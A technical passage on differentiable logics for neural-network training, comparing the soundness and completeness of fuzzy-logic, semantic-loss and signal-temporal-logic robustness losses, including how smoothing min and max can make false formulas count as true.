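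Ślusarz and colleagues traced the failure of Łukasiewicz logic to its implication, which equals 1 whenever the premise's value is no greater than the conclusion's. This is the same fault, since Łukasiewicz implication, min(1 − x + y, 1), is the Łukasiewicz "or" of ¬x and y. Gödel logic does not have this fault in their version because they define its implication as max(1 − x, y).

Gödel and product logic are both sound, so soundness alone can't show which is better for training. In Gödel logic, only the conjunct with the lowest value gets a gradient, and improving any other conjunct doesn't change the conjunction's value. In product logic, raising one conjunct raises the conjunction as long as the other values are above 0. Researchers call a version of this property shadow-lifting, which requires that, starting from equal values, an increase in any single conjunct increases the conjunction.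 Product logic is the only one of the four with both soundness and shadow-lifting.

The condition that values be above 0 matters, though. For (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3) at y1 = 5 and y2 = −1, the atoms have the values 0.89 and 0, so their product is 0. The formula is false and its loss is at its maximum of 1, but the gradient is 0, because the second atom is flat there and the product's slope with respect to the first atom equals the value of the second, which is 0.

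### True formulas that never reach 1

Completeness holds for formulas without negation. A true comparison has a value of exactly 1, "and" returns 1 when both of its parts are 1, and "or" returns 1 when at least one of its parts is 1. So Gödel and product logic are adequate for formulas built from ≤, =, ∧ and ∨, including φ. Łukasiewicz and Yager logic are complete but not sound on the same formulas.

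Negation spoils this in all four. The atom 3 ≤ 1 has the value 0.5, so its negation also has the value 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One of the two is true and the other false, and their values are the same. Ślusarz and colleagues use ¬(5 ≤ 3) as their example, a formula with an easy proof and a value of 0.25. (That number comes from the fraction rule above. Their table defines comparisons with the hyperbolic tangent, which would put ¬(5 ≤ 3) at about 0.96. It is still short of 1.)

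In training, this means the loss never reaches zero. Suppose the specification requires y1 > 4, written as ¬(y1 ≤ 4). For y1 > 4, this formula has the value (y1 − 4)/(y1 + 4), which is 0.11 at y1 = 5, 0.5 at y1 = 12 and 0.92 at y1 = 100. The requirement holds at all three outputs, but training keeps pushing y1 higher because no finite output brings the value to 1. The negation would reach 1 only if y1 ≤ 4 had the value 0. That would require zero to lie between 4 and y1, which is impossible for y1 > 4.

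DL2 has the same difficulty with strict inequality, and handles it with a loss that is discontinuous where the two sides are equal. The fuzzy logics with negation 1 − x keep the value continuous there, but they are not complete.

As with DL2, a slightly stricter atom such as y1 ≥ 4.01 avoids the problem because it has the value 1 whenever it holds. Enforcing the premise of a robustness rule by projection also helps because it removes the negation that the implication would introduce.

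### A different "not" breaks soundness

In 2026, Affeldt and colleagues rebuilt the same four logics around the algebra that logicians use for fuzzy logic. As with DL2, they wanted an implication that satisfies the residuation law. For Gödel logic, this makes p ⇒ q equal to 1 if p ≤ q and to q otherwise. For product logic it is 1 if p ≤ q and q/p otherwise. They then read ¬p as "p implies false". Setting q = 0 in either formula gives

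¬p = 1 if p = 0, and 0 otherwise.

This is the residual negation, which treats every value above 0 as full truth. Let a be the atom 3 ≤ 1, which is false and has the value 0.5.

| Formula | Truth | With 1 − x | With residual negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | false | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ¬a | true | 0.5 | 0 |
| ¬¬a | false | 0.5 | 1 |

With 1 − x, the values are uninformative but never wrong. With residual negation, the true formula ¬a gets the value for complete falsity and the false formula ¬¬a gets full truth. Gödel and product logic are therefore unsound with respect to Boolean truth once they have both these comparisons and this negation. Small changes to the two numbers in a also leave ¬¬a at full truth.

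In the 2026 formalisation, the statement 1 = 2 has the value 2/3. In Gödel and product logic, negating it once gives 0 and negating it again gives 1, so its double negation is fully true even though 1 = 2 is false. Affeldt and colleagues use this statement to prove in Rocq that double negation isn't the identity in these logics, because the proof needs a formula with a value strictly between 0 and 1.

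The new implication can give full truth to a false formula even without explicit negation. One example is the formula on which DL2's residuated implication also failed, (p ⇒ q) ⇒ r at the output (5, 1, 2), where p is y1 ≤ 4, q is y2 ≥ 3 and r is y3 ≥ 3. The fuzzy values of p, q and r are 0.89, 0.5 and 0.8. In Gödel logic, p ⇒ q has the value 0.5, which is below 0.8, so the whole formula gets 1. In product logic, p ⇒ q has the value 0.5/0.89 ≈ 0.56, which is also below 0.8, so the formula again gets 1. With max(1 − x, y) as the implication, Gödel logic gives the formula 0.8.

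None of this contradicts a published theorem. The 2024 paper proves its soundness theorem for the negation 1 − x, and the 2026 paper claims soundness only for the proof rules of these logics. The 2024 guarantee doesn't carry over to the 2026 definitions, but both papers use the names "Gödel" and "product", so someone who reads only the names would have no reason to suspect this.

Łukasiewicz logic changes in the opposite direction. The 2026 paper defines ∧ as the minimum and ∨ as the maximum in all four logics, and uses separate connectives, ⊙ and ⊕, for the sums and products. Łukasiewicz logic keeps the negation 1 − x. When φ is written with ∧ and ∨, its value at A is now 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic. Any formula that uses only these connectives and negation is safe, because their definitions are the same as those of Gödel logic in the 2024 paper. Writing φ with ⊕ instead of ∨ brings the value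 back to 1. The guarantee therefore depends on how the connectives are defined, so the name of a library's fuzzy logic isn't enough to tell whether it holds.

### Mistakes in the comparison formula

The rule for a ≤ b at the start of this section has an absolute value in the denominator, but the tables printed in the 2024 and 2026 papers have a plain a + b. Whenever a + b is negative, the printed rule gives full truth to every false comparison. For −1 ≤ −3, the fraction is 2/(−4) = −0.5, the inner maximum turns it into 0, and the value is 1. The true comparison −3 ≤ −1 gets only 0.5. Specifications about probabilities are unaffected because probabilities are never negative. However, the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities are often negative, so specifications about those scores can be affected.

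With the printed rule, the soundness theorem would fail at its first step, which covers atoms. Coq accepted the 2024 proof, so the definition in the source code probably differs from the one in the table. Anyone who implements the logic from the paper would still get the unsound version.

The 2026 table has a similar problem when a + b = 0. In 2024 the value was 1 if the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. The 2026 table gives 1 whether or not it holds, for both ≤ and equality, so 3 ≤ −3 and 3 = −3 count as fully true.

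Affeldt and colleagues report finding errors in the comparisons in their own earlier pen-and-paper work. They had to scale comparisons into the range from 0 to 1, but didn't prove that their scaling was correct because they thought it was obvious. Proving soundness in Coq required them to show that the values stay in that range, which exposed the mistakes. They say they fixed the mistakes but don't say which formulas were wrong.

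The conjunction step in the proof above, that x · y is 1 only if both values are 1, relies on values between 0 and 1. Without the outer maximum, 3 ≤ −1 would have the value 1 − 4/2 = −1. In product logic, the conjunction of two such atoms would then have the value (−1) · (−1) = 1, so y2 ≥ 3 ∧ y3 ≥ 3 would be fully true at y2 = y3 = −1. Signed gaps in DL2 carry the same danger, since a negative number in one place hides a violation in another.

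### Semantic loss

The incompleteness under negation arises because a fuzzy logic computes a formula's value only from the values of its parts. If a has the value 0.5, so does ¬a, and the logic computes their "or" from these two values without using the fact that one formula negates the other. Gödel logic gives a ∨ ¬a the value 0.5 and product logic gives it 0.75, although the formula is always true.

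Semantic loss, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this by working with the whole formula at once. It applies to formulas about true-or-false variables, such as "the image shows a cat", for which the network outputs probabilities p1, …, pn. An assignment makes each variable true or false. Its probability is the product of pi for each variable it makes true and 1 − pi for each one it makes false, which treats the variables as independent. The probability that the formula is true is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments that satisfy it, and the semantic loss is minus the logarithm of that sum.

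The loss is zero exactly when all the probability lies on satisfying assignments. The logarithm is zero only at 1, so the satisfying assignments must have total probability 1. Since the probabilities of all assignments sum to 1, each violating assignment must then have probability 0.

For x1 ∨ x2 with both probabilities at 0.5, three of the four assignments satisfy the formula, each with probability 0.25, so the formula has probability 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. Product logic also gives 0.75, and it matches the probability whenever no variable appears twice. The two differ on x1 ∨ x1 and x1 ∨ ¬x1. Product logic gives 0.75 for both, but the first has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 1 and loss 0. Since the loss depends only on which assignments satisfy the formula, logically equivalent formulas always have the same loss. However, n variables have 2^n assignments, so adding them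 up one by one is impractical for large formulas.

The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as the network's answer. If a user rounds each probability to true or false, the rounded assignment always has positive probability, so it satisfies the formula whenever the loss is zero. It can also satisfy the formula when the loss is not zero. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 both round to true, which satisfies x1 ∨ x2, but the probability of the formula is 1 − 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.84 and the loss is 0.17.

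The usual networks also cannot reach a loss of exactly zero. They produce probabilities with a sigmoid, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every assignment has positive probability, and the loss is above zero for every formula that some assignment violates. Semantic loss also does not apply directly to φ, whose atoms compare real numbers. At A, y2 is 1, so y2 ≥ 3 is false, and there is no probability from which to compute the loss.

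## What does the sign of STL robustness guarantee?

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the signed difference between the two sides of a comparison, whereas fuzzy logics must map every comparison into the range from 0 to 1. An STL formula is true if its value is positive and false if its value is negative. This holds for every connective in the standard language, including negation. If the value is exactly zero, the formula may be either true or false, and this case causes most of the difficulty in turning STL into a sound loss.

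### Margins over time

STL formulas describe signals, which are measurements taken at successive times, such as the position and speed of a robot. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) formalises a version of STL in which an atom has the form f > c, where f is a differentiable function of the measurements at one time and c is a constant. Formulas combine atoms using the usual connectives and operators for time. For example, □[0,50](v < 10) requires the speed v to stay below 10 at every sampled time in the next 50 seconds. The speed between samples doesn't affect whether the formula is true.

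The robustness value ρ measures how far a formula is from changing its truth value. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010) developed the standard definition, which uses only subtraction, minimum, maximum and a change of sign.

| Formula | When it is true | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| f > c | f exceeds c | f − c |
| ¬p | p is false | −ρ(p) |
| p ∧ q | both are true | min(ρ(p), ρ(q)) |
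| p ∨ q | at least one is true | max(ρ(p), ρ(q)) |
| □[x,y] p ("always") | p holds at every sampled time in the window | the lowest ρ(p) in the window |
| ♢[x,y] p ("eventually") | p holds at some sampled time in the window | the highest ρ(p) in the window |

"Until", written p U[x,y] q, requires q to hold at some time in the window and p to hold from the start of the window up to that time. Its robustness combines a maximum over the times for q with a minimum over the times for p. The robustness formula that Chevallier and colleagues print for it contains an error. When "until" is evaluated at time t and q holds at time s, the minimum over p should run up to s, but the printed one runs up to t + s. The two versions agree at t = 0, but at later times the printed one can give a true "until" formula a negative value, because p may fail after q has held.

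A network's output at a single moment needs none of the time operators. For the running example φ = (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3 ∨ y3 ≥ 3), the robustness value is

ρ(φ) = min(4 − y1, max(y2 − 3, y3 − 3)).

At A = (2, 1, 1) this is min(2, max(−2, −2)) = −2, and at B = (2, 2.95, 2.95) it is min(2, −0.05) = −0.05. Both values are negative, as they should be.

### The sign theorem

For every formula, every signal and every time of evaluation:

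- If ρ > 0, the formula is true.
- If ρ < 0, the formula is false.

As with the fuzzy logics, the proof has to establish both claims together, because negation exchanges them.

An atom with robustness f − c is true when f − c is positive, because then f > c, and false when it is negative, because then f < c. The same reasoning covers a ≤ b, whose robustness is b − a.

**Negation.** If −ρ(p) is positive, then ρ(p) is negative, so p is false and ¬p is true. If −ρ(p) is negative, then ρ(p) is positive, so p is true and ¬p is false.

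The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum of the robustness values of its parts. If the minimum is positive, every part has positive robustness and is therefore true. If it is negative, at least one part has negative robustness and is therefore false.

**Disjunction.** If the maximum is positive, some part is positive and true. If the maximum is negative, all parts are negative and false.

"Always" is a conjunction over the samples in its window and "eventually" is a disjunction over them, so both cases follow in the same way as long as the window contains a sample. "Until" combines the two. Chevallier and colleagues proved a version of the theorem in Isabelle, another proof assistant, for an implementation that approximates min and max with log-sum-exp. Their theorem concerns the limit in which the smoothing disappears.

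If only positive values count as true, STL robustness is sound for the whole language, including negation. It isn't complete, because a true formula can have robustness zero.

If every atom compares a single output with a constant, as in φ, then |ρ| is also a margin within which the outputs can change without changing the formula's truth value. If each output changes by less than |ρ|, so does each atom's value. Taking a minimum or maximum can't enlarge the largest of these changes, so ρ keeps its sign. At A, for example, φ stays false as long as each output changes by less than 2. The margin can be an underestimate. The formula y1 ≤ 4 ∨ y1 ≥ 3 has robustness 0.5 at y1 = 3.5, although it is true for every y1.

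### What zero leaves open

The atoms y1 ≤ 4 and y1 < 4 have the same robustness, 4 − y1. At y1 = 4 this robustness is 0, but the first atom is true and the second is false.

An equality never has positive robustness, even when it is true. Since a = b means (a ≤ b) ∧ (b ≤ a), its robustness is min(b − a, a − b) = −|a − b|, which is 0 when a and b are equal and negative otherwise. A conjunction that contains an equality therefore never has positive robustness either. The formula (y1 < 4) ∧ (y1 > 4), which no output can satisfy, has robustness −|y1 − 4|, the same as y1 = 4, so the robustness value can't distinguish a requirement that holds at one point from one that never holds.

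No continuous robustness value for equality can be positive exactly when the two numbers are equal. If it is positive for a pair of equal numbers, it is also positive for all pairs close enough to that one, and some of those are unequal.

If zero robustness counts as true, the guarantee is exact for formulas built from ≤, ≥ and = with ∧ and ∨. If it counts as false, the guarantee is exact for formulas built from <, > and ≠ with the same connectives. Negation turns each group of comparisons into the other, so neither choice works for a language that includes negation.

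Under the soundness condition for STL that Slusarz and colleagues stated in 2022, a formula is true exactly when its value is above 0. If negation flips the sign, this condition fails whenever a formula has the value 0. The formula's negation then also has the value 0, so neither counts as true, although one of them must be true.

### Turning robustness into a loss

Training could minimise −ρ, but this loss has no lower limit. Even after the formula holds, a wider margin lowers the loss further, so training keeps widening the margin instead of reducing the data loss. The loss max(0, −ρ) is never negative and is zero exactly when ρ ≥ 0, so ρ = 0 counts as satisfying the formula.

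For φ, which contains only non-strict comparisons, this loss is both sound and complete. For strict comparisons, it is unsound. The loss for (y1 < 4) ∧ (y1 > 4) is |y1 − 4|, so gradient descent moves towards y1 = 4, where the loss is zero but the formula is still false. DL2 gives that point a loss of 2ξ. As in the DL2 example, a ReLU whose output must be above 0 can output exactly 0 over a whole region. DL2's loss there is ξ, so the violation is at least detectable, whereas max(0, −ρ) and its gradient are both zero.

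A zero can also come from the way a program computes robustness. Chevallier and colleagues evaluate "always" with a recursion over the samples. At each step where the recursion continues, it takes the larger of the margin and the time until the window opens. Suppose a robot has speeds of 13, 8 and 7 at times 0, 1 and 2, and must stay below 10 throughout. Its standard robustness is the lowest margin, −3. In the recursion as printed, without smoothing, the window opens at time 0, so the first sample contributes max(0, −3) = 0. The later samples contribute 2 each, and the result is 0. This doesn't contradict their soundness theorem, which covers only positive and negative values. But the loss max(0, −ρ) would be zero for a robot that is clearly over the speed limit, and would stay at zero under small changes to its speed.

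Adding a margin γ > 0 to the loss fixes this (this γ is unrelated to the smoothing parameter that Chevallier and colleagues also call γ). The new loss, max(0, γ − ρ), is zero exactly when ρ ≥ γ. Zero loss implies that ρ is positive, so the formula is true by the sign theorem. The loss is therefore sound for the whole language, including negation and strict comparisons. However, it is also positive when a formula holds by less than γ. The table shows both losses for φ, with γ = 0.1.

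| Output | φ | ρ | max(0, −ρ) | max(0, 0.1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | false | −2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| (2, 2.95, 2.95) | false | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| (2, 3, 1) | true | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (2, 3.05, 1) | true | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (2, 3.5, 1) | true | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For φ, the margin has the same effect as tightening every atom by 0.1, to y1 ≤ 3.9, y2 ≥ 3.1 and y3 ≥ 3.1. Some specifications can't be satisfied with a margin that large. For example, the requirement that a probability p be at least 0.95 or at most 0.05 has robustness max(p − 0.95, 0.05 − p), which never exceeds 0.05 because p lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, the loss is therefore at least 0.05 for every network. Equalities have the same problem for every positive γ, since their loss is γ + |a − b|. They need a tolerance larger than γ, such as |a − b| ≤ 0.2.

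### A conjunction with the sign of its smallest part

As in Gödel logic, the minimum gives a gradient only to the lowest conjunct. In 2020 Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed a different conjunction for STL, designed to have the shadow-lifting property. They proved that no conjunction with this property can be both associative and idempotent (p ∧ p has the same value as p). They gave up associativity, so their operator takes all the conjuncts at once instead of two at a time.

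Let the conjuncts have values a1, …, aM, let m be the smallest of them, and let di = (ai − m)/m. The positive constant ν is a hardness parameter. The value of the conjunction is

- Σ m · e^(di) · e^(ν·di) / Σ e^(ν·di), if m < 0
- Σ ai · e^(−ν·di) / Σ e^(−ν·di), if m > 0
- 0, if m = 0.

This value has the same sign as m. If m is positive, every ai is positive, and the formula gives a weighted average of them with positive weights. If m is negative, every term in the numerator is m times a positive number, and the denominator is positive. The conjunction step of the sign theorem uses only the sign of the minimum, so the proof works unchanged for any fixed ν. The same is true of "or", which is defined by negating the parts, applying this operator, and negating the result, and so has the sign of the largest part.

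With ν = 1, φ has the value −1.79 at A, compared with −2 under the minimum. At B, it is −0.05 to many decimal places.

The sign doesn't show whether the gradient is useful. When all M conjuncts are equal, the conjunction has a slope of 1/M in each, as shadow-lifting requires. When they are unequal, improving one conjunct can lower the conjunction's value. For example, with ν = 1, if one conjunct stays at −2 while the other rises from −2, the conjunction rises from −2 to about −1.66 as the second conjunct reaches −0.24, then falls to −1.79 when the second conjunct is 2. Between −0.24 and 0, the second conjunct is still violated, but following the gradient lowers it further.

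The definition that Slusarz and colleagues printed in 2022 has m in place of aᵢ in the positive case, so the weights cancel and the value is m, the ordinary minimum. The sign is still right, but a satisfied conjunction loses shadow-lifting.

### What the formal results cover

In 2024 Affeldt and colleagues proved a soundness theorem for this logic, which had lacked one. The theorem would be vacuous if true and false were +∞ and −∞, because for formulas built from comparisons it would hold even if the logic used the maximum for "and".

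Their theorem instead counts a robustness value ρ of 0 or more as true and a negative value as false, so ρ is at least 0 if and only if the formula is true. It covers ≤, =, "and" and "or", using the conjunction of Varnai and Dimarogonas for "and". The loss max(0, −ρ) is therefore zero exactly when such a formula holds.

Affeldt and colleagues had to leave out negation because 3 = 3 has the value 0, which counts as true, and ¬(3 = 3) has the value −0 = 0, which would also count as true. They considered removing 0 from the domain, but this would complicate the comparisons and create a point where the function isn't differentiable. DL2's approach of pushing negation down to the atoms would also work, with < and ≠ getting the value −ξ at a tie. That would restore the exact guarantee, but the value would be discontinuous at ties and negation would no longer just change the sign.

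Affeldt and colleagues adopted a convention in 2026 that assigns no truth value to 0. This convention allows negation, because 3 = 3 and its negation both have the value 0, so neither counts as true or false. The argument above then gives soundness for the full propositional language at any ν, though the 2026 paper doesn't prove this. The drawback is that a true equality never counts as true.

The machine-checked soundness theorem for STL concerns a proof calculus without negation for STL∞, a limiting version that uses min and max directly. Affeldt and colleagues prove that the conjunction of Varnai and Dimarogonas approaches the minimum as ν grows. STL∞ also has an implication p ⇒ q, whose value is +∞ if ρ(p) ≤ ρ(q) and ρ(q) otherwise. With this implication, a false formula can have the value +∞ even when all the margins are finite. This happens for (p ⇒ q) ⇒ r at the output (5, 1, 2), where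 the residuated implications of DL2, Gödel logic and product logic also fail. The values of p, q and r are −1, −2 and −1, so p ⇒ q has the value −2. Since −2 is below −1, the whole formula has the value +∞, although it is false.

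## What happens when the operators are smoothed or rounded?

The sign theorem for STL assumes exact minimums and maximums, and DL2's theorem assumes exact multiplication of real numbers. Training code often replaces min and max with smooth approximations to get better gradients, and it stores every number with limited precision. Either change can make a false formula count as true.

### Why training code replaces min and max

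Exact min and max send the whole gradient to a single value. *Backward through Time, Algebraically* (Kogkalidis, 2026) calls this selection. If a robot must stay below a speed of 10 and its speed in three samples is 13, 12 and 8, only the first sample gets a gradient, although the second also breaks the limit. When two values tie, as the two disjuncts of φ do at A and B, the maximum has no derivative.

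If the system and the atoms are linear, a mixed-integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) can find the exact trajectory with the highest robustness without using gradients. But the program needs a new integer variable for every atom at every time step, and the solving time grows exponentially with the number of these variables (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020, *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*).

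*Smooth Operator* (Pant, Abbas and Mangharam, 2017) compares methods for planning the trajectory of a point that must avoid one square and reach another. With 200 time steps, a mixed-integer tool took 54 seconds on average to find a satisfying trajectory, while a gradient-based search on a smoothed robustness value took about 4 seconds. The mixed-integer tool did not finish when it also had to maximise robustness.

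### The log-sum-exp bounds

Pant and colleagues use the standard smooth replacement, log-sum-exp. For m values a1, …, am and a hardness parameter k > 0, it is

smax(a1, …, am) = (1/k) · log(e^(k·a1) + … + e^(k·am)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The smooth minimum is smin(a1, …, am) = −smax(−a1, …, −am).

Let M be the true maximum of at least two values. The sum inside the logarithm contains the term e^(k·M), and all its other terms are positive, so the sum is greater than e^(k·M). None of the m terms exceeds e^(k·M), so the sum is at most m · e^(k·M). Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives

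M < smax ≤ M + (log m)/k.

Applying this to the negated values gives the bound for the minimum:

min − (log m)/k ≤ smin < min.

The error is largest when all the values are equal, and it shrinks quickly as the gap between one value and the rest grows. With two values and k = 10, the error is 0.069 at a tie, 0.031 when the values differ by 0.1, and about 0.000005 when they differ by 1.

In return, every value gets a gradient. The slope of smax with respect to ai is e^(k·ai) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the values, so the slopes are positive and add up to 1. For the robot's three speeds, the smooth minimum with k = 1 has slopes of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005.

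Smoothing a conjunction preserves soundness, but smoothing a disjunction can break it. A smooth conjunction is always lower than the exact one, so if it is positive, the exact value is positive too. It loses completeness, though, because it can be negative when the formula is true. For (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3) at y1 = 3.95 and y2 = 3.05, both margins are 0.05, but with k = 10 the smooth value is 0.05 − 0.069 = −0.019. A smooth disjunction is always higher than the exact one, so it can be positive when every disjunct is false.

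Negation swaps the error directions of conjunction and disjunction. The value of ¬(p ∧ q) is −smin(p, q), which equals smax(−p, −q), so a negated conjunction has the upward error of a disjunction. Negation therefore has to be pushed down to the atoms, as DL2 does, before one can tell which operators are unsafe.

### A false formula with a positive value

At B = (2, 2.95, 2.95), the formula φ = (y1 ≤ 4) ∧ (y2 ≥ 3 ∨ y3 ≥ 3) is false, and both disjuncts have margin −0.05. With k = 10, their smooth maximum is

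(1/10) · log(2 · e^(−0.5)) = −0.05 + 0.069 = +0.019.

The atom y1 ≤ 4 has margin 2, which is so much larger than 0.019 that the smooth minimum of the two is still 0.019 to many decimal places. The smoothed robustness ρ of φ is therefore positive, so the loss max(0, −ρ) and its gradient are both zero at B, and training would stop there.

Increasing k fixes the failure at B, where the value turns negative once k exceeds (log 2)/0.05, about 13.9. But with the same formula, k must exceed 69 at (2, 2.99, 2.99), and for every finite k some outputs are close enough to the threshold to fail.

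The smoothing error grows with the number of disjuncts, so longer disjunctions can give the wrong verdict further from the threshold. "Eventually" is a disjunction over samples. If a robot stays 0.5 short of its goal at every sample, then with k = 10 the smoothed value of "eventually reach the goal" becomes positive at 149 samples, since log 149 is just above 5. "Always" errs in the opposite direction, so a robot that meets a requirement with a margin of 0.5 at all 149 samples gets a negative value. Kogkalidis describes both effects as a verdict that depends on the formula's duration.

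Gödel logic loses its guarantee in the same way if a program smooths its maximum. Two false atoms, each with the value 0.95, have a smooth maximum of 1.019 at k = 10. Clipping this to 1 keeps it in the truth domain, but the false disjunction still counts as fully true.

DL2 uses max only inside its atoms, in max(a − b, 0). Because DL2's value is a loss, the safe error is an overestimate rather than an underestimate, so replacing max with log-sum-exp, which overestimates it, cannot give a violated formula zero loss. But the smoothed atom (1/k) · log(1 + e^(k·(a − b))) is positive for every a and b, so no formula ever reaches zero loss, and the smoothed logic is only vacuously sound. Capucci and colleagues, whose quantitative linear logic also has smooth connectives, ask for a low loss instead of a zero one.

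### A margin as large as the error

One fix is to keep log-sum-exp but require a larger smoothed value. Pant and colleagues prove that the smoothed robustness of a formula differs from the exact robustness ρ by at most δ, which depends on the formula and on k but not on the trajectory. (Their atoms measure the distance to a set, and they smooth this distance too, which adds to δ.) A user can compute δ in advance and make it as small as desired. If the smoothed value is above δ, the exact value is positive and the formula is true. They use this to end a search early, stopping as soon as the smoothed value reaches δ. Strictly, the value should exceed δ, because reaching it guarantees only ρ ≥ 0, not ρ > 0.

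They also estimated the error experimentally on 1,000 random trajectories for each formula length and found it small. This suggests that the error is small for typical trajectories, but the guarantee depends on the worst-case error.

*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) gives rules for computing the error bound on a nested formula. Each operator adds its error range to the worst error among its parts. For φ with k = 10, the atoms have no error, the disjunction can be too high by up to 0.069, and the conjunction can lower the result by up to another 0.069. The smoothed value of φ is therefore at most 0.069 above the exact one, so a margin of 0.07 makes the loss sound. At B, the smoothed value is 0.019, well below that margin.

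With log-sum-exp, only disjunctions raise the value, and a disjunction of m parts raises it by at most (log m)/k. These errors add up with depth but not across neighbouring parts, so the margin a formula needs is the largest total along any path from the whole formula down to an atom. For example, "within 50 samples, reach a state that lasts for 6 samples" contains one disjunction of 50 parts, so it needs a margin of (log 50)/10 = 0.39 at k = 10. Nesting a second "eventually" of the same length inside it doubles the margin to 0.78.

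Welikala and colleagues point out that k can differ between levels, which helps when parts of a formula have different scales. Some formulas still leave little choice of k. If a formula requires a probability to be at least 0.95 or at most 0.05, no network can satisfy it by more than 0.05, so the required margin is attainable only when k is above 13.9.

### A maximum that errs downwards

Gilpin and colleagues keep log-sum-exp for the minimum but replace the maximum with the softmax-weighted mean:

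(a1·e^(k·a1) + … + am·e^(k·am)) / (e^(k·a1) + … + e^(k·am)).

This is an average with positive weights that favour the larger values, so it never exceeds the true maximum. Both operators now err only downwards. If negation is applied only to atoms, induction on the formula shows that the smoothed robustness never exceeds the exact robustness. A positive smoothed value therefore guarantees that the formula is true, for every k. At B, the average of −0.05 and −0.05 is −0.05, so φ correctly gets a negative value.

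Completeness holds only in the limit as k → ∞. At (2, 3.01, 2.9), φ is true because the y2 disjunct holds with margin 0.01, while the other disjunct has margin −0.1. With k = 10, the weighted mean of the margins is −0.017, so φ looks false. With k = 100, the mean is 0.01, which correctly indicates that φ is true.

Gilpin and colleagues prove that the smoothed value approaches the exact one as k grows, but they choose k by dividing by the gap between the two largest values, which fails when those values tie. A different estimate avoids this. If a value lies d below the maximum, its weight relative to the maximum's is e^(−k·d), so it pulls the mean down by at most d · e^(−k·d), which is never more than 1/(e·k). The total shortfall is therefore at most (m − 1)/(e·k), even when values tie.

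Gilpin and colleagues simulated a robot that had to avoid an obstacle, visit a target and reach a goal from random starting points. The trajectories had an average exact robustness of 0.174 with their measure at k = 1, and −0.120 with log-sum-exp for both operators, where a negative value means the specification is violated. An upward error would lower the average in this way, but so would a search that gets stuck. At low k, their robot also arrived early and stayed as long as possible in each region, which makes it less sensitive to disturbances. They used k = 10 in a second scenario with a narrow tunnel, because a measure that underestimates robustness too much would make the only path appear to violate the specification.

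Kogkalidis found through automated tests that the weighted mean isn't monotone, so raising one value can lower the result. With k = 10 and one disjunct at 0, raising the other from −0.5 to −0.1 lowers the mean from −0.003 to −0.027. The soundness proof still holds, because it uses only the fact that the mean never exceeds the maximum. But the gradient pushes a disjunct down whenever it is more than 1/k below the mean. This does little harm in a single disjunction, since one true disjunct is enough.

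Kogkalidis instead proposes mellowmax, which is log-sum-exp with (log m)/k subtracted. It is monotone, and its value no longer drifts with the length of the signal. For disjunction it errs downwards, as soundness requires, but Kogkalidis defines conjunction as its mirror image, which errs upwards. At B, the disjunction correctly gets −0.05, but the conjunction of −0.05 with 2 then gets +0.019. The false formula φ therefore has the same positive value as under log-sum-exp, with the error now coming from "and" instead of "or". Using mellowmax for "or" and the log-sum-exp minimum for "and" would avoid this. Both err downwards, so the induction above applies, and both are monotone. However, "or" would no longer be the negation of "and" applied to negated parts.

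Whether a smoothed measure should err upwards or downwards depends on what the user wants to prove. A user searching for an input that breaks a rule needs a negative value to guarantee a violation. For this purpose, Welikala and colleagues swap the approximations used by Gilpin and colleagues, replacing the minimum with the weighted mean and the maximum with log-sum-exp. The resulting measure never underestimates the exact value, and it equals the negative of Gilpin and colleagues' measure applied to ¬φ.

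### Operators that keep the sign exactly

A third kind of operator always has the same sign as the min or max it replaces, but its value isn't close to it in general. The Varnai–Dimarogonas conjunction is one example. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta introduced another in 2019, a robustness measure built from arithmetic and geometric means. According to Gilpin and colleagues, this measure is sound and complete but not differentiable everywhere.

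No operator of this kind can have a useful gradient everywhere. A continuous conjunction of two values that has the sign of the smaller one must be 0 whenever one value is 0 and the other is positive. Raising either value alone from the point where both are 0 therefore leaves the result at 0. So at that point, where both conjuncts are exactly on their thresholds, the operator either has no derivative or has a zero gradient.

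The table compares the options on a false and a true instance of φ, with k = 10, and with ν = 1 for the Varnai–Dimarogonas operators.

| Operators | B = (2, 2.95, 2.95), false | (2, 3.01, 2.9), true |
|---|---|---|
| Exact min and max | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Log-sum-exp, minus a margin of 0.069 | −0.05 | −0.031 |
| Log-sum-exp for "and", weighted mean for "or" | −0.05 | −0.017 |
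| Mellowmax for both | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Varnai–Dimarogonas | −0.05 | 0.01 |

A formula can be hard to satisfy even when the sign of the measure correctly shows whether it is satisfied. In the simulation by Gilpin and colleagues, the measure based on arithmetic and geometric means reached an average exact robustness of −5.467, far worse than either smooth alternative, and found no path through the tunnel. They suspect this is because the measure has many local optima and is hard to optimise because it isn't smooth. They also ran it in different software with a different optimiser, so the comparison is rough.

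### What GradSTL's theorem covers

GradSTL, a system by Chevallier and colleagues, applies log-sum-exp to two values at a time, with γ in place of 1/k, so a smaller γ gives a closer approximation. When γ is 0, the system uses exact min and max.

Their version of the sign theorem covers only the limit of the smoothed robustness as γ goes to 0. They also proved in Isabelle that the system computes the derivative correctly for γ > 0. Training runs with γ > 0, so only the derivative theorem applies to it.

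With γ = 0.1, GradSTL's operators give φ the value +0.019 at B. This doesn't contradict the soundness theorem, since the value at B tends to −0.05 as γ shrinks. But how small γ must be to make the value negative depends on the output. It must be below 0.072 at B and below 0.0144 at (2, 2.99, 2.99). Chevallier and colleagues generate the code automatically from the verified definitions, which rules out many programming mistakes but not this error, because the error is in the definitions.

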